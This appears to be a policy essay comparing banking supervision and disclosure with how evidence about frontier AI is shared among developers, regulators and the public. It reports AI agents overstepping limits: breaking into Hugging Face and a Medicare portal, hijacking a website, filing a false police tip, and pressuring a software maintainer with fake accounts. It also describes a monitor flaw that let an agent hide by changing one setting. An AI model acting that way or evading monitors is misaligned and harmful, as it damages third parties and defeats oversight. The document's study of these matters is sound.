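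Nobody had properly checked whether First Republic's and Signature's reports were useful to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reviews most listed companies' reports, but not those of banks without a parent holding company. The FDIC reviewed these two banks' reports instead, and its staff filled in spreadsheets showing whether each required section was included. FDIC staff told GAO that the agency's main mission is the safety of the banking system and doesn't expressly prioritise investor protection. Shareholders of the two banks lost more than $29 billion.

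GAO wants Congress to reconsider who reviews these reports, which now come from 11 banks. A change of reviewer might not have been enough in 2023, since Silicon Valley Bank's parent already fell under the SEC and still left out its breaches. GAO therefore also asked the SEC for guidance on when a breach matters to investors. The SEC refused because banks set their limits so differently, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, warned of "unintended consequences" (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins, GAO clash over request to remedy factor*). One such consequence might be that banks loosen their limits to have fewer breaches to publish. Signature raised its liquidity limits in December 2021 after breaching them, even though it had no duty to publish the breaches.

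### Who reads the reports

Ordinary depositors don't seem to read Pillar 3 reports much. *Web usage analysis of Pillar 3 disclosed information by deposit customers* (2021) analysed a Slovak commercial bank's server logs from 2009 to 2012. Visits to the Pillar 3 pages were most frequent at the beginning and end of the year, and interest was weak after the financial turbulence had passed. The logs cover only one bank and can't show whether visitors understood the pages. *Understanding the patterns of information-seeking behaviour related to pillar 3 disclosures* notes that such logs are hard to obtain and cover single banks, and proposes using public data on web interest instead.

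Market discipline can still work despite this, because a few professional investors are enough to move a price. GAO interviewed 11 of them, from rating agencies, fund managers and firms of share analysts. Most found banks' disclosures useful, but most also said they couldn't accurately compare the amounts that different banks set aside for bad loans, because banks estimate them differently. Some had the same trouble with interest-rate models, since one bank might report the effect of a two-point rise and another the effect of a much larger one. One rating agency found some regulatory data easier to compare because the categories are clearly defined. These complaints are a reason to prefer the fixed templates in Pillar 3 to the flexible ones. However, an earlier EBA assessment found that banks had left some templates partly or entirely empty, with no explanation.

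It is hard to tell whether Pillar 3 reports move prices, partly because banks publish them at the same time as their accounts. If a bank's share price jumps that day, investors may be reacting to its reported profits.

The evidence from before Pillar 3 is indirect. Using 1990s data on 729 banks in 32 countries, the economists Erlend Nier and Ursel Baumann found in 2006 that banks that disclosed more held more capital for a given level of risk. Disclosure may have made managers more careful, but a well-capitalised bank also has less to hide, so the capital may have come first.

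### Readers with money at risk

Shareholders don't always want a bank to be careful, even though they have the most to lose. Suppose the invented bank, which has €6 billion of CET1, can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining €8 billion or losing €12 billion. The gamble loses €2 billion on average, but shareholders gain €1 billion on average because they can't lose more than their €6 billion. Bondholders, depositors or the deposit insurer would bear the rest of the loss. A shareholder who understood the Pillar 3 report perfectly might therefore want the bank to take more risk.

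Depositors with balances above the insurance limit get none of the gains from a bank's risk-taking, so they should want caution. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases study of 2023 bank failures* (2026) reports that depositors with substantial uninsured funds were far more likely to run in spring 2023 than insured retail customers. But they reacted very late, and then so fast that managers had no time to change anything. The US government then guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, which gives large depositors at other banks less reason to study their bank's accounts.

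Bondholders have a good reason to anticipate a bank's problems, because they can get out only by selling to someone else or waiting for the bond to fall due. Stress tests offer a way to check whether investors learn anything from official disclosures, because supervisors usually publish the results separately from banks' accounts.

### Stress tests and share prices

In February 2009 the US Treasury announced that the 19 largest American bank holding companies would undergo a stress test. Supervisors published the results for each bank on 7 May. Ten of the banks were short of capital by a total of about $75 billion.

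*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) used an event study to find out whether investors learned anything from the stress test. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return a statistical model would have predicted, usually from movements in the wider market. The difference is the abnormal return, so a share that rises by 4% when the model predicts 1% has an abnormal return of 3%.

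Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would have a shortfall, but not how big it would be. Banks with larger shortfalls had more negative abnormal returns, after allowing for an estimate of what investors expected. Morgan argued on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2011), that the test may have helped quell the panic by giving investors new information. But the government had also promised capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise its own, which must have calmed investors too.

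Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, extended the work to nine announcements between 2009 and 2015. They thought earlier results were mixed partly because of how the studies averaged returns. If one bank's share price rises by 3% on the news and another's falls by 3%, the average change is zero, although investors have learned something about both. So they also averaged the size of each abnormal return over three days, ignoring its direction. They did the same for credit default swaps, which insure investors against a bank's default and become more expensive when default looks more likely.

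| Average over the nine announcements | Stress-tested banks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | 0.87% | 0.76% at large banks not in the test |
| Size of the abnormal return, up or down | 2.75% | 2.38% at large banks not in the test |
| Size of the abnormal change in the price of default insurance | 4.18% | 3.72% at the same banks in the months before |

The tested banks' share prices moved more than usual after all nine announcements, and significantly more after seven. The movements were larger at riskier banks and at those with more debt. Shares in banks outside the test also moved, especially those that normally rose and fell with the tested banks' shares, which suggests that investors were also learning about the industry.

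The default-insurance prices are less encouraging, because they moved significantly more than usual only in 2009. In later years, traders of this insurance seem to have learned little from the tests. Flannery and colleagues suggest that the hypothetical recessions looked too unlikely to matter. But Pillar 3 relies heavily on creditors to discipline banks, and they seem to have reacted least.

The study also tested Goldstein and Sapra's objection that official results discourage private research. After disclosure began, more analysts followed the tested banks, and their forecasts did not become less accurate or more varied. The tested banks also did not reduce their lending to one another. The period was mostly calm, as the researchers point out, so disclosure might do more harm in a crisis.

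They also found that tested banks didn't significantly change their mix of loans in response to the results. They counted this as good news because they were looking for distortions in lending. It is a little disappointing for market discipline, because investors had reacted but managers apparently kept lending as before. The data covered only broad categories of loans, though, so managers may have become more careful within a category.

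Publishing stress test results seems to make banks easier to judge. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* covers tests from 2009 to 2019 and uses disagreement between rating agencies as a sign that a bank is hard to understand. The agencies disagreed less after the American results came out. Tiwari's *Stress Tests and Bank Opacity* finds that mid-size American banks that ran their own tests became more opaque while they didn't have to publish the results.

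### European tests that passed failing banks

The European tests of the same period show that published results can mislead. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. That November Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank used harsher assumptions and concluded that four of the country's banks needed €24 billion.

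The newly founded EBA ran the next European test and published the results in July 2011. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed easily, with a projected capital ratio of 10.4% against a threshold of 5%. In October the governments involved had to break it up. Dexia relied on short-term borrowing to finance long-term assets, including many southern European government bonds, and its lenders stopped renewing their loans. The test measured capital and didn't assess whether a bank could keep its funding.

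Investors who trusted the pass mark in the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test would have done badly. But the EBA also published thousands of figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's bonds, which investors could use to run a harsher test of their own. The economists Giovanni Petrella and Andrea Resti found that share prices did respond to the 2011 disclosures. The American test of 2009 had been stricter about who passed, and banks with a shortfall had to raise capital, with public money available if they couldn't. Supervisors with no money to offer may hesitate to announce that a bank is in trouble.

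### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse is probably the hardest case for Pillar 3, because its published ratios were good when it collapsed. At the end of 2022 it reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1%. Its liquidity coverage ratio, the 30-day liquidity measure in KM1, averaged 144% in the last quarter, even as customer deposits fell by CHF 138 billion.

Credit Suisse's customers had several other reasons to leave. The bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it had lent to, collapsed in 2021, and it lost CHF 7.3 billion in 2022. On 14 March 2023 it reported material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting. The next day the chairman of its largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money, and the share price fell by about a quarter. That evening the Swiss central bank and FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements.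 Deposits kept leaving, and on 19 March UBS agreed to buy the bank for CHF 3 billion.

The two ratios may have been accurate. A capital ratio counts losses the bank has already recorded, and a liquidity ratio depends on assumptions about how many depositors will leave. Neither measures whether customers believe that the bank has a future. Holders of the bank's additional tier 1 bonds could see that its capital was far above the level at which it would have to cancel coupons, but FINMA then ordered it to write about CHF 16 billion of the bonds down to zero. Bondholders have contested the order in court.

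A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that by 2022 the parent bank was meeting its own capital requirements only because of a concession FINMA had granted in 2017. The group's good ratio therefore did not fully show where the capital was.

Investors recognized Credit Suisse's weakness months before it collapsed. The cost of insuring its debt against default hit a record in autumn 2022, when its ratios still looked healthy. Its managers responded by announcing a restructuring that October and raising CHF 4 billion from shareholders, but customers were already leaving and the restructuring didn't bring them back. I would count this as discipline that came too late to help, rather than a failure by investors to notice.

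### Publication as a check on the supervisor

Publication can also let outsiders judge the supervisor, even if they have no money in the bank. A member of parliament or an academic can compare Dexia's pass in the July 2011 stress test with its collapse that October, even years later, when the figures are useless to investors. The Swiss public had no such opportunity with Credit Suisse until after it failed, when FINMA disclosed that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action.

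Since 2025 the Federal Reserve has been in a long argument about this use of publication, particularly for the stress-test models over which banking groups had sued it. The Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on a proposal to publish the models' equations, variables, assumptions and rationales, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

The test results help to set a binding capital requirement, so supporters think banks should know how the Fed arrives at them. Fed governor Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, said that the proposed changes would improve accountability and build confidence that the process is fair. He also expected the comments to improve the models. Bowman complained that the programme had never had a meaningful appeals process (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).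 The existing process did have some use, since Morgan Stanley got its buffer reduced that year.

Michael Barr, who led the Fed's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank, cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he argued that publishing the models and scenarios would lead to less conservative models and let banks game the test. Suppose the published model assumes that the invented bank loses 6% of its €30 billion of company loans in a recession, whatever industry the borrowers are in. The bank could then switch to riskier companies, which pay more interest, without raising its projected loss of €1.8 billion. If the true loss would be 10%, or €3 billion, the bank would be short by €1.2 billion, and the test wouldn't show it.

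The event study of the earlier tests can't rule this out. It found that banks didn't change their loan mix, but the models were mostly private at the time, and its data couldn't show switching within a loan category.

Barr also thought that public comment would make the tests stagnate. In February 2026 the Fed proposed to keep banks' buffers at their existing levels instead of updating them from that year's test. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented again and called those levels outdated. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the June results showed the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020, but that the buffers stayed the same. Updated buffers might well have been lower for some banks, so the freeze didn't simply favour the industry.

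The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one. It will ask for comments on its scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028 so that it includes only results from models that have been through public comment, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

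Anyone may comment on the Fed's stress-test models, but banks have the most money at stake and the staff to do it. They will presumably look hardest for errors that make their capital requirements too high. Public comment may therefore make the Fed accountable mostly to the industry unless academics or public-interest groups take part. One outside critic, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, thinks the stress test is becoming hollow. He thinks the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

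Barr has described an alternative that would also keep the test flexible. According to Banking Dive, he accepts that capital levels would be less tailored to each bank and would compensate with individual capital requirements. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, objected that this would abandon the move towards transparency. Barr's individual requirements would closely resemble Pillar 2 add-ons, and the Fed would have to decide how much to publish about those too.

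## What evidence about frontier AI is confidential today, and what is public?

Bank supervisors have a legal right to collect evidence and then decide how much of it to publish. Officials who oversee frontier AI developers often don't have that right. The EU has it under its AI Act and California has a narrower version, but the American and British governments learn most of what they know about unreleased models from developers who share it voluntarily.

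### The EU

The AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

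The Act doesn't say in much detail what the provider has to write down. The European Commission (2025) filled that gap with a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. Providers can follow the code or show compliance another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. The Safety and Security chapter was written with only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, its drafters explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

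Under the chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The report describes the model, the risks the provider looked for, the tests it ran, the safeguards it added, and its reasons for going ahead, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The provider can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it. If the AI Office accepts that a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit a shorter interim report first and the full report up to 15 working days late, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

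Signatories publish summaries of their model reports and general safety frameworks, leaving out anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. But they only have to publish these "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the provider is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or safer.

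Suppose a developer tests whether its new model helps people with no biology training plan the production of a dangerous virus. With the model they get 12 of 20 steps right, and without it they get 5. The AI Office should receive these figures and a description of the test and of the filters the developer has added. In its published summary, the developer might say only that the model gives some help and that filters reduce the risk. Another developer might describe a much worse result in almost the same words, because the code has no equivalent of Pillar 3's fixed templates.

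The code's Transparency chapter, also from the European Commission, covers more routine documentation, such as how the provider built the model and what the model is meant to do. Companies that build the model into their own products receive part of this documentation, and the AI Office can get the rest on request. The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the model's training data.

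Article 78 of the EU AI Act is the counterpart of the banking secrecy rule in Article 53 of the Capital Requirements Directive. It binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets (including source code), inspections and audits, security interests, and legal proceedings. They may still issue warnings and share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. As in banking, the duty falls on the officials, so a developer may still publish its whole model report.

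Article 78 lets authorities request only data that is strictly necessary and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it, whereas the Basel Committee wants bank supervisors to be able to request anything material. Bank supervisors can look back over decades of examinations, and the SVB reviews depended on old letters. The AI Office may find it harder to look back in this way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or order a provider to withdraw one.

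### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts most duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. A threshold based on computing power could miss a strong model trained efficiently. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether to change the definitions.

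A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and when it uses outside assessors. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

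Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model by the day of its release. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far third parties were involved. Many developers already published such information voluntarily, but the legislature found that the reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient.

California's law allows developers to redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects. Pillar 3 has a similar rule for banks, but it also requires them to publish something more general in place of the missing item, which California does not. Developers don't have to send the state the full version, but they must keep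 it for five years, so officials could presumably obtain it in an investigation.

A second set of evidence goes to the state in confidence. Developers use their new models internally, sometimes for months, before they release them. About every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. If the invented developer used its model internally from January and released it in June, the public would have no right to information about its risks in the meantime.

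Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. These reports, the internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share the incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The incident reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks.

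| | Deadline for reporting an incident | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Nothing automatic |
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | A yearly report with anonymised totals, from 2027 |
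| New York | 72 hours | A yearly report from the new office |

Anonymised totals may do little to hide companies' identities, because only a handful of companies meet California's definition of a large developer and readers who follow the news could often guess which of them a report describes. The ECB can avoid this problem because its published averages cover more than 100 banks.

Developers have a modest incentive to comply. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. But the law also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and failure to follow a published framework, so outsiders can use the public documents to accuse a developer of breaking the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards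 that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed with that reading. An outside group could not have made this complaint if the framework had been confidential.

### Government tests in the US

Government testers see evidence that no developer publishes. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that CAISI can test the models again after release, and that developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions let testers measure what a model can do, which is hard if it refuses to answer. OpenAI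 and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that these had been renegotiated.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary federal framework for early access to certain advanced models, mainly to protect national cybersecurity (Mondaq). The White House worked out the details with developers over the summer and decided not to publish them. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know what the framework contained. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave some of the draft's terms: the government would have 30 days to review a model before release, and the developer would have to limit its own employees' access during that time and log everyone who used the model.

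The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The evaluation standards are classified (Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

This is more secretive than Pillar 2. The Basel Committee asks supervisors to publish the criteria they apply to all banks, even if they keep the findings on each bank private, whereas here the criteria are secret too. Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a detailed list of the hacking skills that worry the government could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on a test they knew. But without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that passed faced a demanding test.

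The results have also become harder to find. CAISI used to publish some evaluations, including one of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the findings. Others think the connection might bring more money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

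In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for it. By the end of the year, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments with deadlines includes publishing the auditors' findings, whereas a bank's auditors sign a public opinion on its accounts.

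### Government tests in the UK

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release under voluntary agreements, which it has no power to require. It publishes more than the American centre now does. In late 2024 the two jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each. In December 2025 the UK institute used tests of more than 30 models to describe general trends, much as the ECB publishes averages.

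AISI has even published an embarrassing case of its own. In a July 2026 test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI replayed the scenario to find out why, and described the failure in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI reported that no harm resulted. Few bank supervisors have published anything comparable about an examination while the bank was still open.

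Often, though, the public hears about a government test from the developer. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported in the system card for its ChatGPT agent that the institute's testers had found several "universal" jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different questions. Readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of the findings and its response to them. An American bank that disclosed its examiners' findings without permission would break the law.

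### What developers publish themselves

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a new model. It usually covers the model's abilities, safety test results and safeguards. Many are long and frank, and they contain much of what outsiders know about how frontier models misbehave. But each developer chooses its own tests and layout, so the results in one card often have no counterpart in another. Developers also used to choose when to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. California's law now prohibits such a delay for models above its threshold.

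Some developers also write risk reports arguing that their safeguards are good enough for the dangers they have found. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside reviewers will get a copy with few or no redactions and are supposed to publish their opinion of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work.

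Such reviewers can tell the public whether the hidden parts support the argument without revealing them. Banking has no close equivalent, because a supervisor knows whether a bank had a good reason to omit an item from its Pillar 3 report but normally keeps that opinion to itself.

The weakness is that the developer chooses the reviewers and sets the terms. In a note in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR said that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to review and approve the text. METR added that this wasn't true of its other published reports. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

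Outside investigators have sometimes had more access after an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

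Since 2025 the OECD has also published developers' answers to a common international questionnaire about how they manage AI risks. Answering is voluntary, and about 20 organisations did so in the first round. The questionnaire resembles the descriptive tables in Pillar 3 more than the templates.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate in September that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do or whether companies were keeping their own commitments. That is slightly overstated, given the risk reports. But California's quarterly summaries don't help lawmakers, because the law restricts them to officials with a specific need to see them and doesn't provide for sharing them with the legislature.

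### Two incidents that authorities heard about late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

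Probably none of the rules above would have brought the news sooner. Under California's law, most critical safety incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A health portal breach with minor effects probably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have reported it to a California office, and foreign governments aren't on the list of bodies to which officials may forward reports. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches looks more promising, but the AI Act is meant to protect people in the EU, and the victim was in Australia.

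In the other case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with several others in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

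California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline also depends on the developer knowing about it. A developer that rarely checks what its agents have done will therefore discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. Bank examiners inspect banks themselves, and the Basel Committee expects them to verify what banks report. No official routinely checks the logs of a developer's agents in this way.

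Developers sometimes know about an incident and don't disclose it. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes an incident from May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. Reuters reported it on 4 September and said that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier but kept it secret.

OpenAI has since published many such cases, 19 of them by mid-October according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June. Anyone can read these accounts, unlike SVB's 31 open findings, which depositors could not see. But the affected organisations needed to know months earlier, so that they could fix the vulnerabilities in their websites and warn the people whose data had leaked. Yearly reports and system cards do little to help with that.

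### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
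| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Government's power over releases | Can block a dangerous model | Must approve a model before release | Can block a model that is unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government by far the most evidence. Its evaluators would test models before release and also before companies used them internally, a stage that California covers only with quarterly summaries. The regulator could also make companies state limits on how fast their models' capabilities may grow, and keep to them. To enforce those limits, officials would need to monitor unreleased models continuously, through something like the joint team that the ECB assigns to each large bank.

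The bill is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors first published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, since Maloy is a Republican. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

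Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, the government would get most of its information from the verification organisations, so it would depend on how good they were and whether they reported awkward findings. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have more to argue about after a bad test result before they blocked a model.

The public would gain less. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills almost entirely by the powers they would give to officials. The original FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, included model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports. It was also meant to replace varying state rules with national ones (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). None of the three current bills would override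 stronger state laws, so what developers publish under California's rules would stay public.

Lawsuits might also make some evidence public. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Plaintiffs could demand internal documents, and courts often unseal some of them. That would show the public how a company had handled a particular accident, though probably years later.

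### What international panels can see

Two international groups of experts assess the science of AI risk for governments. One, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the *International AI Safety Report*. It has about 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organisations. The report's first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The other group is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 over the objections of the United States.

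Neither group can require a developer to hand over anything. Both mostly review academic papers, government reports, and what developers choose to publish, including system cards. Reviewers from AI companies can point out mistakes in the report by Bengio's group, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Some of these reviewers and institute staff must know about unpublished results, but those who signed confidentiality agreements can't share them, and the writers can't cite evidence that readers have no way to check. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves.

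If the invented developer publishes only that its model gives some help with producing a virus, the panels can't learn that the figures were 12 steps and 5. The AI Office would know the figures, and an American or British tester might have found something similar independently. Two developers could both have alarming results, and a panel surveying the published evidence would still call it inconclusive.

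The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and alert it to models that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can demand documents from a developer if the panel makes a well-founded request, and can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The experts have the same confidentiality obligations as officials, so they can use what they see to advise the AI Office but can't put it in a public report.

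## Should frontier AI oversight adopt a formal line like Basel's?

In banking, national laws and the Basel framework settle most questions about who may see which information. Frontier AI has partial rules and a good deal of voluntary sharing. Verdict reported that Pablo Hernández de Cos, while chairing the Basel Committee, urged world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI. An analyst told Verdict that this could end up like "trying to fit a square peg through a round hole".

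The case for copying the banks' division of evidence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials who oversee developers need some evidence that developers can't safely publish.
2. Without a rule, developers choose what outsiders see.
3. A rule would make published evidence comparable, and would make developers account for what they withhold.
4. So the law should define a confidential channel and a public one, and say what belongs in each.

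The conclusion also depends on the assumption that whoever receives the confidential evidence can act on it. Bank regulators rarely have to mention this assumption because they already can.

### Evidence that developers can't safely publish

METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 is good evidence that some material has to stay private, at least for a while. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the results. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting was enough to hide an agent. Another flaw left some agents' work unmonitored until Anthropic fixed it, less than a day after METR reported it. Anyone who read about these flaws while they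 still existed, possibly including a misbehaving agent, would have known how to avoid the monitors.

Bank supervisors keep their findings secret for other reasons, mainly to prevent runs and to encourage banks to be frank with them. A run can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived, but AI developers face much less risk from disclosure. If customers leave a developer after a bad safety finding, the developer loses money, but its models are no more dangerous than before.

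Frankness matters in both banking and AI oversight. Charnock and colleagues expect that some employees will hold back in front of evaluators, or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators can't see. A court may also order a developer to hand over documents it has shared with an outsider. American bank examiners' opinions have some protection in lawsuits, but a private evaluator has only a contract, which can't bind a court. A confidential channel created by statute might therefore get franker evidence than a voluntary one.

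The evidence about AI can also be dangerous in itself, a reason for secrecy that banking mostly lacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* points out that most AI risks involve an adversary, such as a person who misuses a model. A working jailbreak or the materials from the invented developer's virus test would help an attacker, whereas a list of a bank's bad loans doesn't help anyone make more of them. Details of how a company guards its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, would help thieves. Developers also have ordinary trade secrets, but keeping those protects the company more than the public.

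Some people would still publish nearly everything, and they have a reasonable case. Most people exposed to the risks never agreed to them, companies will be tempted to call embarrassing facts dangerous, and outside researchers catch mistakes that a handful of officials would miss.

Much of what they want is compatible with keeping some evidence private. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR read unpublished material from Anthropic and then publicly argued, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

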